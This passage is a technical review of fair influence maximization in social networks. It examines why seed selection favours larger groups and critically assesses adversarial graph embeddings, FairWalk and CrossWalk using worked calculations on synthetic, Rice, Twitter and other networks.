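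The synthetic graphs used to test embeddings are generated without this preference for well-connected people. Real minorities may therefore be more disadvantaged than those in the graphs, or less disadvantaged if their members form links more actively.

### Where the cluster centres fall

Clustering minimizes a total over everyone in the network, so a centre lowers that total most where it brings many people closer to a centre. The larger group has 70% of the people, so it attracts most of the centres. But group size alone would give it only about 70% of the seeds, and a proportional allocation leaves a fairly small gap in reach (see the calculation below). The gap is large only if the smaller group gets less than its proportional share of the seeds.

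Sparse links can cause this disparity. A person with few links has an adjacency row with few 1s, and such rows differ in few places. The smaller group's points therefore lie closer together than the larger group's. If k-means is applied directly to the rows, starting with one centre per group, the larger group accounts for about 84% of the remaining squared distance, or about 93% with the link counts reported in 2020. Additional centres can then reduce the total more by going to the larger group. An autoencoder compresses the rows before clustering, so these percentages indicate only the direction of the effect.

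The number of clusters also affects how many seeds the smaller group gets. Khajehnejad and colleagues used four clusters in 2020. With a budget of 40 seeds split equally among them, the smaller group would get ten seeds if it formed one cluster of its own, but it might get almost none if its members were spread over clusters dominated by the larger group. Khajehnejad and colleagues warn that all the seeds might come from one group, but they do not report how many each group received. The claim that seeds chosen on an ordinary embedding fall mostly in the larger group is therefore an inference from the unequal reach, supported by what Ali and colleagues found for greedy seeds.

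### Why cascades rarely cross

As in the proof that returns diminish, we can randomly decide in advance which links succeed and keep only those. The synthetic graph has about 53 links between the groups, and each succeeds with probability 0.03. On average fewer than two succeed, and in about a fifth of runs none do. In those runs, no number of seeds in the larger group can inform anyone in the smaller one.

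A link that survives helps only if the message gets to one end of it, and this becomes unlikely over even short distances. Bashardoust, Friedler and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Access Disparities in Networks using Edge Augmentation*, compare a direct link with several separate two-step routes between the same two people. If the activation probability is α, the message gets through the direct link with probability α and through at least one of t routes with probability

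$$1 - (1-\alpha^2)^t.$$

Matching one direct link takes 34 such routes at α = 0.03 and 101 at α = 0.01, the value used for Rice.

With a higher activation probability, the message may reach the other group but arrive late. Ali and colleagues constructed a network with groups of 26 and 12 people and an activation probability of 0.7. The two seeds that maximized total reach got the message to 48% of the larger group and 16% of the smaller one. If only people reached within four steps are counted, the shares fall to 44% and 8%. With a limit of two steps, they fall to 36% and zero. The reach of a job advertisement by its deadline can therefore be more unequal than its final reach suggests.

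### Seed placement and link density

A rough calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, separates the effect of where the seeds are from the effect of how densely each group is linked. Suppose that each person who receives the message passes it on to x new people in their own group on average, where x is the activation probability times the average number of links within the group. Those people pass it on to x² more, and so on, so a seed reaches

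$$1 + x + x^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-x}$$

people in its own group, including itself. In the synthetic graph, members of the smaller group have about 3.7 links within it and members of the larger group about 8.7. With an activation probability of 0.03, x is 0.11 in the smaller group and 0.26 in the larger, so a seed reaches 1.13 and 1.35 people respectively. Even in the larger group, most of the people reached are seeds.

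Seeds in the larger group reach very few people in the smaller one. Each reaches 0.007 people there on average, so 36 such seeds together reach about 0.25.

The table gives the reach of 40 seeds in the smaller group and then in the larger one. A split of 4 seeds from the smaller group and 36 from the larger represents a heavily skewed choice, and a split of 12 and 28 is proportional to group size.

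| Links in the graph | 4 seeds in the smaller group, 36 in the larger | 12 in the smaller, 28 in the larger |
|---|---|---|
| As the stated probabilities imply | 3% and 14% | 9% and 11% |
| As counted in the 2020 paper | 3% and 20% | 9% and 16% |
| Between-group probability raised to 0.015 | 6% and 14% | 11% and 12% |

These figures are calculated as if each seed were an average member of its group and no two seeds reached the same person. Accounting for overlap would lower the larger group's reach in the second row by about two points and every other figure by about half a point or less.

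With the stated probabilities, the skewed choice produces a gap of about 11 points and a proportional choice leaves about two, so seed placement explains most of the gap and link density explains the rest. With the 2020 link counts, a proportional choice still leaves about seven of the 17 points, so density matters nearly as much as placement. Closing the gap would require placing about 14 of the 40 seeds in the smaller group under the stated probabilities and about 18 under the 2020 counts. Du and colleagues derive an exact split of this kind for a simpler model of spread.

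The two causes are related. Sparse links reduce how far each seed's message spreads and make a selection method less likely to choose seeds in the sparse group.

Under the stated probabilities, moving eight seeds to the smaller group lowers the expected number of people reached only slightly, from about 54 to 52. When seeds make up most of the people reached, their placement affects who gets the message more than how many people get it.

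### Rice is a less separated network

The Rice network fits this explanation less well. The younger students have 513 links among themselves and 1,779 to the older ones, according to Khajehnejad and colleagues, so a younger student has on average about 11 links within the group and 18 outside it. The network still shows homophily, because younger students make up only 22% of it but account for 37% of younger students' links. But they do not form a separate community the way the smaller group does in the synthetic graph. The embedding may also reflect other divisions, such as the students' residential colleges.

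Older students also have more links, about 48 each compared with about 29 for younger students, counting links to both groups. At an activation probability of 0.01, a younger student who receives the message would pass it to about 0.29 new people on average, and an older student to about 0.48. These estimates are rough. They are too low in that people whom a message reaches tend to have more links than average, and too high in that many of those people's friends already have the message.

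Extending the calculation to both groups gives a reach of about 9% for the younger students and 19% for the older ones if 4 of the 40 seeds are younger. With nine younger seeds, which is roughly proportional to the group's size, the reaches are 14% and 17%. Seed placement again makes a large difference, but for a different reason than in the synthetic graph. Here the message crosses between groups often enough that, with only four younger seeds, older seeds account for nearly half of the younger students reached, compared with about a twentieth in the synthetic graph. The younger students do worse because older seeds mostly inform other older students, who are more numerous and better connected.

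The number of links between the groups is uncertain. Ali and colleagues used the same two age groups and report the same numbers of links within them, but 3,350 links between them instead of 1,779. With 3,350, the figures of 0.29 and 0.48 would become 0.45 and 0.53, and two students from different groups would be almost as likely to be friends as two from the same group. Ali and colleagues also say they compared four age groups and presented the two with the highest disparity. The gap between these two is therefore not typical of age groups at Rice, and even less typical of social networks in general.

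### Why greedy selection also favors the larger group

Greedy selection favors the larger group because a seed there usually adds more people to the total. In the synthetic graph, a seed in the larger group with nine links, about the average, adds about 1.37 people. A seed in the smaller group would need about 11 links to add as many, but the average there is four, and most graphs built this way would have nobody in the smaller group with that many. Each further seed in the larger group adds less, but with 40 seeds the decline is too small for greedy selection to choose many from the smaller group.

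Real networks show similar results. In an example from a Dutch school, Saxena and colleagues found that messages from seeds chosen for total reach mostly failed to reach the small community. *Fair Influence Maximization in Hypergraphs* (2026) studies hypergraphs, in which one link can join more than two people, and measures how each possible next seed would change total reach and disparity. The seeds that would add the most people would generally also produce the most unequal spread.

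This conflict can sometimes be avoided. *Seeding Network Influence in Biased Networks and the Benefits of Diversity* (2020) also finds that choosing the most central people can leave out under-represented communities, but it proves that, under a certain condition, a more equitable choice of seeds increases total reach as well. Data on computer scientists from the publication database DBLP often met this condition. In such a network, the larger group's advantage comes from a poor rule for selecting seeds.

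Greedy selection already favors the larger group because its members spread the message further. Clustering an embedding adds a second cause of this bias, because the larger group contains more people and accounts for more of the distance between points. Clustering would therefore favor that group even if its members spread the message no further than anyone else.

### What makes the gap larger or smaller

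If separation between the groups causes the disparity, adding links between them should reduce it. In *CrossWalk*, Khajehnejad and colleagues tested this on two-group synthetic graphs. They kept the link probability within each group at 0.025, raised the probability between groups, and averaged the difference in the groups' reach over all budgets from 1 to 40 for each graph. When the between-group probability reached 0.015, the disparity disappeared both for greedy seeds and for seeds chosen on a plain DeepWalk embedding, although neither method corrects for fairness. They explain that the network then tends toward a single community in which both groups are in the same position.

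More crossings alone cannot account for this, so the additional links must have changed which people the methods chose. As the last row of the table shows, a skewed choice of 4 and 36 seeds would still leave a large gap at 0.015, while a proportional choice would leave almost none. One would expect the choice to change, because a random walk from the smaller group now crosses in more than half of its steps, so DeepWalk can no longer keep the groups far apart. For greedy selection, the same rough calculation shows the advantage of an average seed in the larger group falling from 19% to 7%.

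*[Re] CrossWalk*, an independent replication, reproduced the *CrossWalk* results on influence maximization only in part, because the published settings did not always give similar results. The finding for greedy seeds has separate support. Ali and colleagues tried between-group probabilities from 0.001 to 0.025 and also found higher disparity when the groups had fewer links between them, though the two papers share three authors. *Information Access Equality on Network Generative Models* (2021) found an effect in the same direction in a different kind of network, where newcomers prefer well-connected people. Less homophily made access more equal when few of the seeds were in the minority, but when many were, the effect could depend on whether messages passed between the groups as easily as within them.

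Ali and colleagues also varied the group sizes and the number of seeds. Disparity was higher when the groups were more unequal in size, and on the Rice network it rose as seeds were added. Adding seeds does not help the smaller group much if most of them are in the larger one.

They also conclude that lower activation probabilities can produce more disparity, but this can hold only over part of the range. At 0.01, the message hardly spreads beyond the seeds. Even if all 30 seeds were in the larger group, the message would reach only about 10% of that group, so the gap could not come close to the 28 points they found at 0.05. At a probability of 1, the message reaches everyone who has any connection to a seed, and the gap nearly vanishes. The gap must therefore peak somewhere in between, and a test at one activation probability is a poor guide to the gap at another.

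## Does hiding group membership from the embedding even out the spread?

If an ordinary embedding keeps the groups apart and clustering then favors the larger one, a natural remedy is to train an embedding in which the groups overlap. In 2020, Khajehnejad and colleagues proposed adversarial graph embedding, which trains the autoencoder together with a second neural network, the discriminator, which learns to tell the groups apart. They believed they were the first to use embeddings for fair influence maximization, and Saxena and colleagues also describe the method as the first of its kind. In the 2020 experiments, the method narrowed the gap between groups with little loss of total reach. The explanation of why it works is less convincing than the results, and part of the improvement may come from the rule used to pick seeds.

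### Training against a discriminator

The method borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces data such as images, a second learns to tell them from real ones, and training improves the two in turn. Here the first network is the embedder, which turns each person's adjacency row into a point. The discriminator gives each point a score. Training adjusts each network to lower its own loss:

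$$L_D = D(Z_{\text{small}}) - D(Z_{\text{large}}), \qquad L_E = L_{\text{recon}} - \beta L_D.$$

$Z_{\text{small}}$ and $Z_{\text{large}}$ are the points of the smaller and larger groups. D can be read as the discriminator's average score for a set of points. $L_{\text{recon}}$ is the error in reconstructing the adjacency rows, and β is a positive weight.

The discriminator's loss, $L_D$, is low when the smaller group has low scores and the larger group has high ones. The embedder's loss includes $L_D$ with the opposite sign, weighted by β, so the embedder learns to place the points where those scores no longer separate the groups. Suppose the smaller group's average score is 0.2 and the larger group's is 1.0. Then $L_D$ is −0.8, and with β = 0.5 the separation adds 0.4 to the embedder's loss. Moving the points until the averages are equal removes this penalty, which lowers the total loss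 if the reconstruction error rises by less than 0.4. Giving the smaller group the higher average would lower the loss further, but the discriminator would then learn the new difference. Training can settle only when no scoring rule available to the discriminator separates the groups.

β therefore sets how much accuracy the embedding gives up to mix the groups. At β = 0 the result is an ordinary autoencoder. If β is very large, the easiest solution is to put everyone at the same point, where no discriminator can separate the groups but clustering has nothing to work with. Khajehnejad and colleagues leave the value of β to their published code.

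The training loop has five steps:

1. Train the autoencoder alone to reconstruct the adjacency rows.
2. Train the discriminator alone on the resulting points, while the groups are still apart.
3. Take a batch of people and adjust the embedder to lower $L_E$, keeping the discriminator fixed.
4. Recompute the points of the same people and adjust the discriminator to lower $L_D$, keeping the embedder fixed.
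5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 over all batches for a set number of passes, and keep the embedder.

The first two steps matter because an untrained discriminator's scores would push the points in arbitrary directions. Training alternates because an embedder trained against one fixed set of scores could stop those scores from revealing group membership, yet leave the groups just as far apart in some other direction.

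Under this formula, the discriminator can lower its loss without limit by multiplying all its scores by ever larger numbers. Methods with this kind of loss normally limit how quickly the score can change between nearby points, but the paper states no such limit. Without one, β has no fixed meaning, because doubling every score has the same effect on the embedder as doubling β.

A second sensitive attribute brings a second discriminator, with its own weight:

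$$L_E = L_{\text{recon}} - \beta_1 L_{D_1} - \beta_2 L_{D_2}.$$

Using a separate discriminator for each attribute hides each one individually but does not always hide their combination. Suppose younger women and older men occupy one region of the embedding, younger men and older women occupy another, and all four combinations are equally common. Each region then has as many women as men and as many younger people as older ones, so neither discriminator can predict its attribute from the region. A seed rule that favors the first region would still favor younger women over older women.

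### Two ways of picking seeds

Normal Selection runs k-means on the embedding with one cluster per seed and takes the centre of each cluster as a seed. Khajehnejad and colleagues were concerned that these centres might still come from one group, so they added a second rule, Fair Selection. It divides the network into k clusters and takes s seeds from each, for k × s seeds in all. In each cluster, it finds the s people nearest the centre and counts how many belong to each group. It then splits the cluster by group and runs k-means again within each part, with as many clusters as that group's count. The centres of these smaller clusters are the seeds.

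Take a cluster of nine people whose points lie on a line, with three seeds to choose:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | larger | larger | smaller | larger | smaller | larger | smaller | larger | larger |

The average position is 5, and the three people nearest to it are at 4, 5 and 6. One is in the smaller group and two are in the larger, so the groups get one and two seeds respectively. The smaller group's members are at 2, 5 and 8, with their centre at 5. The larger group's members form two clusters, one at 0, 1 and 4 and the other at 6, 9 and 10. The clusters' average positions are 1.67 and 8.33, and the people nearest to these are at 1 and 9. Fair Selection therefore picks the people at 1, 5 and 9.

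The number of seeds each group gets depends on who is near the centre. If the three members of the smaller group were at 0, 2 and 10 instead, the three people nearest the centre would all belong to the larger group, and the smaller group would get no seeds despite making up a third of the cluster. If its members were at 4, 5 and 6, it would get all three seeds. Saxena and colleagues, however, describe the rule as giving each group seeds in proportion to its size, which would mean one seed for the smaller group in every case. The published rule produces proportional seeds only on average, and only if the embedding has mixed the groups well.

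The published algorithm also contradicts the text on the number of clusters. Its first line sets the number of clusters equal to the number of seeds, so each cluster gets one seed. Fair Selection then picks the most central member of the group that the person nearest the centre belongs to. This will often be the same person Normal Selection would pick. The paper does not report how many clusters it used for Fair Selection, so the size of the rule's effect is hard to judge.

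### What the 2020 experiments found

Khajehnejad and colleagues tested the method on the Rice friendship network and on the two-group synthetic graph. They compared it with greedy selection, seeds from the ordinary autoencoder embedding, and the algorithm of Tsang and colleagues, which is designed to meet fairness rules such as maximin. They report the results in charts without stating the values.

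On both networks, the adversarial method with Fair Selection reached more of the smaller group than greedy selection and the ordinary embedding did. It reached only slightly less of the larger group, so reach was similar in the two groups and total reach was about the same. Khajehnejad and colleagues call this a dramatic reduction in disparity and describe their results on other synthetic graphs as qualitatively similar.

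On the Rice network, the adversarial method reached more people in total and had lower disparity than Tsang and colleagues' algorithm. On the synthetic graph, the two methods had similar disparities, but the adversarial method reached more people in total and a larger share of each group.

That second result is surprising because a method that reaches a larger share of both groups also raises the lowest share reached in either group, which is what maximin is meant to maximize. Tsang and colleagues' algorithm only approximates the best solution, so a maximin baseline could have fallen short of the best available outcome on this graph. Otherwise, the baseline was following the diversity rule. The paper does not state which rule the baseline used.

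With two sensitive attributes, the adversarial method had lower disparity than greedy selection on both. Its disparity was comparable to that of Tsang and colleagues' algorithm, and it ran faster. The text doesn't name the attributes or the network.

The comparison with the ordinary embedding is fair in one respect, because that baseline used the number of clusters that gave it the most even spread. But Khajehnejad and colleagues do not say how many times they trained each embedding, and the results of both neural networks and k-means can vary with their random starting points.

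### Does mixing the groups equalize their reach?

The argument for the method starts from an exact formula. Let U be the set of people who have the message at the end of a run, and let $q_S(U)$ be the probability of that outcome with seed set S. The reach of the smaller group is

$$r_{\text{small}}(S) = \sum_U q_S(U)\,\frac{|U_{\text{small}}|}{|V_{\text{small}}|},$$

where $U_{\text{small}}$ is the part of U in the smaller group and $V_{\text{small}}$ is the whole group. The same formula holds for the larger group. Khajehnejad and colleagues reason that if the likely outcomes include similar shares of both groups, the expected reaches will also be similar. They then propose to bring this about by giving the groups similar distributions in the embedding and choosing seeds where the points are dense.

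The first step is sound, because if the shares differ by at most δ in outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1 − ε, the expected reaches differ by at most δ + ε. But "likely outcomes" has to mean a very large set of outcomes, since no single outcome is likely. With 40 average seeds in the synthetic graph, the most likely outcome is that nobody else receives the message, which happens only about once in 4,000 runs under the stated link probabilities.

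Moving two people's points closer together in the embedding does not make either more likely to inform the other, because the cascade runs on the original links. In an ordinary autoencoder embedding, nearby people tend to have similar neighbours, so a seed's position helps predict whom it can reach. Adversarial training weakens this relationship across groups, where it matters most, by placing people from different groups side by side even if no short path connects them.

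The spread can remain uneven even when the embedding hides group membership. Suppose there are two groups of four people, with no links between the groups. In the first, everyone knows everyone else, while the second is a chain in which each person knows only their immediate neighbors. A flexible embedder could place each member of the chain right beside a member of the first group, making the two groups' distributions almost identical. A flexible decoder could still tell the points apart and reconstruct every link. With an activation probability of one half and one seed in each group, the message would reach, on average, 81% of the first group and at most 56% of the chain.

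The same example also counters Khajehnejad and colleagues' argument that it is safe to choose seeds in the embedding because the embedding is invertible, meaning that one can reconstruct the original graph from it. Invertibility guarantees only that the embedding preserves the information about the links. K-means uses the distances between points, which can predict the cascade poorly even when the reconstruction is perfect.

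In practice, an embedding cannot fully hide the groups and still allow perfect reconstruction of the graph. In the synthetic graph, a member of the smaller group has on average 3.7 links within the group and 0.35 outside it, so a list of its neighbours nearly always reveals its group. If the decoder can recover that list from the node's point in the embedding, a discriminator of similar power could identify the group from the same point. The groups can appear mixed only to a weaker discriminator, or to the extent that the embedding has lost the links that reveal group membership.

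The paper illustrates the reconstruction on a small graph but reports no error for the networks in the experiments. Even a high accuracy could be misleading, because links are rare. In the synthetic graph, a decoder that predicted no links would be correct for about 98.5% of pairs. The evidence that the groups are mixed is also visual. A stricter check would be to train a new classifier on the finished embedding and measure how often it identifies a person's group.

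A weaker version of the argument holds. If the groups are well mixed, the people near cluster centres, and therefore the seeds, will include both groups roughly in proportion to their size. Differences in link density would still leave a gap between the groups in the synthetic graph. By the rough calculation in the previous section, it would be about two percentage points under the stated link probabilities and about seven under the link counts given in the paper.

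If those link counts are right, the two groups' similar reach in the 2020 charts needs a further explanation. The smaller group may have received more than its proportional share of seeds, or the seeds chosen from it may have been unusually well connected. The number of seeds in each group would help settle this, but the paper does not report it.

### The embedding or the seed rule?

The method changes both the embedding and the seed rule, so its success could come from either. Khajehnejad and colleagues used Fair Selection in all the reported experiments because it did better than Normal Selection, but they do not show that comparison. Separating the two effects would require testing each embedding with each seed rule.

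| | Seeds at or near cluster centres | Fair Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | reported in 2020 | not reported |
| Adversarial embedding | reported in *CrossWalk*, with k-medoids | reported in 2020 |

The missing test, Fair Selection on an ordinary embedding, would show how much the discriminator contributes, which could be little. If the smaller group formed one of four clusters in the ordinary embedding, as in the case described earlier, taking the same number of seeds from each cluster would already give that group close to its proportional share.

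Fair Selection also changes how far apart the seeds are. In the nine-person example, taking the three people nearest the centre would give seeds at 4, 5 and 6, while Fair Selection chooses 1, 5 and 9. Seeds that are farther apart overlap less in whom they inform, so this could raise total reach and offset a loss from choosing less connected seeds in the smaller group. This might be one reason total reach hardly fell in the 2020 experiments.

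*CrossWalk*, which shares three authors with the 2020 paper, comes closest to testing the embedding alone. It used the adversarial embedding as a baseline on the Rice network and the two-group synthetic graph, and chose 40 seeds by k-medoids without splitting the clusters by group. Averaged over five runs, the adversarial embedding produced less disparity than DeepWalk, but reduced it much less than the *CrossWalk* method did.

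This suggests that the adversarial embedding can help without Fair Selection, but it does not isolate the effect of the discriminator. DeepWalk learns from random walks and the adversarial embedding from adjacency rows, so they would probably lead to different seeds even at β = 0. The right comparison would have been an ordinary autoencoder with the same k-medoids rule.

Both papers omit two simpler controls. One is to choose seeds at random, which on average gives each group seeds in proportion to its size. In the synthetic graph, where seeds make up most of the people reached, random seeds might reach nearly as many people as carefully chosen ones. The other is to fix each group's number of seeds in advance and then cluster an ordinary embedding within each group. This would need no additional data, because Fair Selection already requires knowing everyone's group. If it did as well as the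 full method, there would be little reason to hide group membership from the embedding.

### Later tests by other researchers

Lin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Influence Maximization in Large-scale Social Networks*, tested the adversarial method on Facebook networks from three universities, with 7,322, 8,990 and 29,634 people. They used an activation probability of 0.01 and budgets of up to 100 seeds, and ran each experiment ten times. On all three networks, the adversarial method reached fewer people than every other method, including simply choosing the people with the most links, and the other methods all reached about the same number.

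The adversarial method's disparities were relatively small in these tests, but this is hard to interpret because its reach was also low. Lin and colleagues measure disparity as the difference between the highest and lowest group reach, which tends to shrink when a message reaches fewer people in every group. They also computed a score by multiplying this difference by the size of the network and subtracting the result from the total number of people reached. The adversarial method scored poorly because its total was low.

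They suggest that reach is low because the adjacency rows are too long for the neural network to find the patterns that matter for influence. If so, its seeds may have been close to random, which would also tend to produce a low reach and a modest disparity. Random seeds would have been a useful control here too.

The long rows also limit the size of network the method can handle. On three larger networks, the smallest with 280,200 people, it ran out of memory on a computer with 128 gigabytes. A full adjacency matrix for 280,200 people has about 78.5 billion entries and would take about 314 gigabytes at four bytes each. Feng and colleagues say that the resources needed for training grow exponentially with the number of users. The published algorithm suggests growth closer to the square of that number, since each person's row has an entry for every other person, but even that makes the method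 impractical for a large social network.

Feng and colleagues compared the method with their own on samples of a few thousand users from the social media platforms Weibo and Digg. They ran it only for gender, because they consider it limited to attributes with two values. For the same reason, *CrossWalk* leaves the method out of its tests on networks with three groups. The limit comes from the published loss, which subtracts one group's score from the other's. Khajehnejad and colleagues say that their approach extends naturally to more groups, but they give no loss for that case.

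Feng and colleagues also say that the method cannot handle several attributes at once, but the 2020 experiment with two attributes contradicts this. Two of the networks used by Lin and colleagues also combine two attributes, each with two values. One of them divides people into faculty and students, and into senior and junior members.

Feng and colleagues found that the adversarial method and *CrossWalk* were both rather unstable in reach and fairness on the Weibo and Digg samples. They blame the clustering that both methods use to choose seeds, and found their own greedy rule much more effective. But their method also learns a different embedding, from records of past cascades, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clustering.

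Gender was also an easy test of fairness on these samples. Weibo's users were 53% female and 47% male, and Feng and colleagues found only small differences in fairness between methods there. They had no user profiles for Digg, so they assigned genders at random in realistic proportions. These genders were unrelated to who was linked to whom, so an ordinary embedding would not separate men from women, and the adversarial method had nothing to remove.

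Some instability is likely even if the training works perfectly. When the groups are fully mixed, chance largely determines which group the people nearest the cluster centres belong to. In the synthetic graph, the smaller group would get 12 of the 40 seeds on average, with a standard deviation of about three. By the earlier rough calculation, three seeds more or fewer would change the gap in reach by about three percentage points, which is more than the two-point gap that proportional seeds would leave under the stated link probabilities. Lin and colleagues also found noticeable variation between runs on one of their three university networks, and attribute it mainly to the randomness of deep learning.

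## Does steering random walks across group boundaries even out the spread?

Adversarial training is meant to hide a group difference that is already strong in the embedder's input. When embeddings are learned from random walks, one can change that input instead. DeepWalk and node2vec place people close together if they appear near each other in the walks, so walks that cross between groups more often should bring the groups' points closer together. FairWalk (2019) and CrossWalk (2021) both change how likely a walk is to follow each link, but they add no links, and the message still spreads over the original network. In the CrossWalk paper's tests, CrossWalk reduced disparity much more than FairWalk did, with little loss of total reach. The most likely reason is that it gave the smaller groups more seeds, but the published results do not include seed counts.

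### FairWalk acts only at the boundary

Rahman and colleagues built FairWalk as an extension of node2vec and used it to recommend friends. At each step, the walk picks one of the groups among a person's neighbours with equal probability, then picks a neighbour from that group. If someone has nine neighbours in their own group and one outside it, the probability of crossing to the other group is 10% in DeepWalk and 50% in FairWalk.

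If all of a person's neighbours belong to the same group, FairWalk doesn't change the probabilities of a walk's next step from that person. This is the usual case in the synthetic graph with groups of 150 and 350 people. Under its stated link probabilities, about 70% of the smaller group and 86% of the larger group have no link to the other group. A walk among these people moves as it would in DeepWalk until it reaches someone with a link to the other group. Khajehnejad and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small group whose paths to other groups all pass through one member. FairWalk does not bring a walk to that member any sooner.

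### How CrossWalk finds the boundary

CrossWalk first gives every person v a boundary score, m(v). It runs r short random walks from v on the original network, each with d positions including the start, and calculates the share of positions that are in other groups:

$$m(v) = \frac{\text{positions outside } v\text{'s group}}{r \times d}.$$

In the six-person network, persons 1, 2 and 3 form the triangle group, and persons 1 and 2 can reach persons 4, 5 and 6 only through person 3. With many walks of three positions each, person 3 scores about 0.19, and persons 1 and 2 each score about 0.06. Persons 1 and 2 score above zero because some of their walks step to person 3 and then out of the group.

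CrossWalk then replaces the weight $w_{vu}$ of each link from v to a neighbour u, which is 1 if all links are equally strong, with a new weight:

$$w'_{vu} = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,\dfrac{w_{vu}\,m(u)^p}{\sum_{z \in N_v} w_{vz}\,m(z)^p} & \text{if } u \text{ is in } v\text{'s group,} \\[3ex] \dfrac{\alpha}{|R_v|}\,\dfrac{w_{vu}\,m(u)^p}{\sum_{z \in N_v^c} w_{vz}\,m(z)^p} & \text{if } u \text{ is in another group } c. \end{cases}$$

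Here $N_v$ is the set of v's neighbours in v's own group, $N_v^c$ is the set of v's neighbours in group c, and $|R_v|$ is the number of other groups represented among v's neighbours. The walk follows each link with probability proportional to its new weight.

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the probability that the walk leaves the group from a person who has neighbours both inside and outside it. This probability is divided equally among the other groups the walk could enter. The positive parameter p sets how strongly the walk is biased towards neighbours with high boundary scores. For a person with no neighbours outside the group, α scales all the weights equally and has no effect, so only p steers the walk.

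Suppose a person has three neighbours in their own group, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and one neighbour outside it. With α = 0.5, the probabilities of the next step are:

| Neighbour | DeepWalk | FairWalk | CrossWalk, p = 1 | CrossWalk, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group, score 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Same group, score 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Same group, score 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
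| Outside the group | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

FairWalk and CrossWalk cross the boundary equally often from this person. When a step stays inside the group, CrossWalk is more likely than FairWalk to move to someone closer to the boundary. Setting p to 0 would remove this preference and give the values in the FairWalk column.

In the six-person network, with α = 0.5 and p = 1, a CrossWalk walk starting at person 1 has a 77% chance of moving to the gateway first, compared with 50% for FairWalk and DeepWalk. Its chance of reaching the other group in two steps is 38%, compared with 25% for FairWalk and 17% for DeepWalk.

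### When the scores are zero

The formula is undefined if all of a person's same-group neighbours score zero, because it then divides zero by zero. This can happen deep inside a large group, where no walk from those neighbours leaves the group. The published pseudocode handles people with no neighbours in their own group, but not this case.

How often the problem arises depends on the length of the scoring walks, which the paper doesn't give. An independent re-implementation, *crosswalk reproduction* by Kretschmar, Sträter and colleagues, uses 1,000 walks of length 5 per person in its example. With walks that short, anyone more than five links from another group scores zero. One could keep the original weights wherever all scores are zero, but the walk would then wander there as it does in FairWalk.

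If only some of the neighbours score zero, the formula works, but the walk never moves to them. These people would appear in few walks other than those that start from them, so there would be little data for placing them in the embedding.

### Why a high α has limits

A high α makes a walk more likely to leave its group, but also more likely to come straight back. Suppose two people in different groups are linked, and neither has any other outside neighbour. A DeepWalk-style walk at one of them crosses with probability α, returns with probability α, and so on until it moves into the interior of one group. The probability that it ends up in the interior of the other group is

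$$\alpha(1-\alpha) + \alpha^3(1-\alpha) + \dots = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

This is 33% at α = 0.5 and 41% at α = 0.7, and it can't exceed 50%. At α = 0.99, the walk would cross the same link 99 times on average before leaving it. Most walks would end before then, so they would consist almost entirely of the two people the link connects. Such walks bring those two people together in the embedding but do little to bring the rest of their groups together.

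A low α can instead make crossing less likely than in an ordinary walk. Khajehnejad and colleagues point out that CrossWalk has this effect when α is smaller than the share of a person's neighbours who are outside their group. On the Rice network, they used α = 0.5. About 63% of younger students' links go to older students, so the reweighting makes a typical younger student's walk cross less often. It increases crossing from older to younger students by a much larger amount, because only about 11% of older students' links go to younger ones.

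If every student has friends in both age groups, a long CrossWalk walk with α = 0.5 takes half its steps among the younger students, who make up 22% of the network. An ordinary walk takes 14% of its steps there. CrossWalk therefore makes the younger students appear in many more people's walks, which could move them closer to the centres of clusters.

### The tests with 40 seeds

Khajehnejad and colleagues learned DeepWalk embeddings from the reweighted walks and chose 40 seeds by k-medoids on each of four networks.

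| Network | Group sizes | Activation probability | α | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 344 and 97 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Twitter | 2,598, 782 and 180 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Two-group synthetic | 350 and 150 | 0.03 | 0.7 | 4 |
| Three-group synthetic | 300, 125 and 75 | 0.03 | 0.7 | 4 |

On Rice and the two-group graph, CrossWalk lowered disparity from the plain DeepWalk level much more than FairWalk or the adversarial embedding did, and it reached only slightly fewer people in total. Results were similar on the three-group graph, where the comparison left out the adversarial embedding because it handles only two groups. Each figure for an embedding method is an average over five runs.

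The charts show disparity as a variance, which makes improvements look larger than they would as differences in reach. They also don't show each group's reach, so readers can't tell how much of the change came from gains in the smaller group and how much from losses in the larger one.

Another weakness is that the paper uses different values of α and p for different networks without explaining how they were chosen. If they were chosen by trying several values on the same networks, CrossWalk had an advantage over DeepWalk and FairWalk, which have neither parameter. The α values also go against the paper's advice to use a larger α where there are more links between groups. Such links are 18% of the total on Rice and about 3% in the two-group synthetic graph, but α is 0.5 on Rice and 0.7 on the synthetic graph.

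Khajehnejad and colleagues attribute the improvement to the most central people in the new embedding, who are close to several groups and so spread the message to all of them when chosen as seeds. In the two-group synthetic graph, this effect is too small to explain much. Even if all 40 seeds were in the larger group and each had one link to the smaller group, the message would reach only about 1.2 people there through those links, or less than 1% of the group. A large fall in disparity must therefore come from placing more seeds in the smaller group.

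The placement of seeds matters even more in the three-group graph. The link probability is 0.025 within each group, 0.001 between the two larger groups, and 0.0005 between the smallest group and either of the others. A member of the smallest group has about two links on average, and about nine of its 75 members would have none. A method can reach those nine only by choosing them as seeds, and random walks give no information about where to place them in the embedding.

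### What the Twitter result measures

The Twitter network has 2,598 politically neutral users, 782 liberals and 180 conservatives. On this network, FairWalk increased disparity compared with DeepWalk, while CrossWalk reduced it and reached more people. Khajehnejad and colleagues note the FairWalk result but do not explain it.

The message spreads very little in this test. The network has 6,677 links, so a user has 3.75 neighbours on average. With an activation probability of 0.01, a typical user would pass the message on to about 0.04 people. A seed needs 100 neighbours to inform one of them on average. Except where seeds are that well connected, the result mostly reflects who was seeded. The 40 seeds make up 1.1% of the network, and the published chart's scale ends at 1.5%, or about 53 people. The methods' total reach can therefore differ by only about a dozen people.

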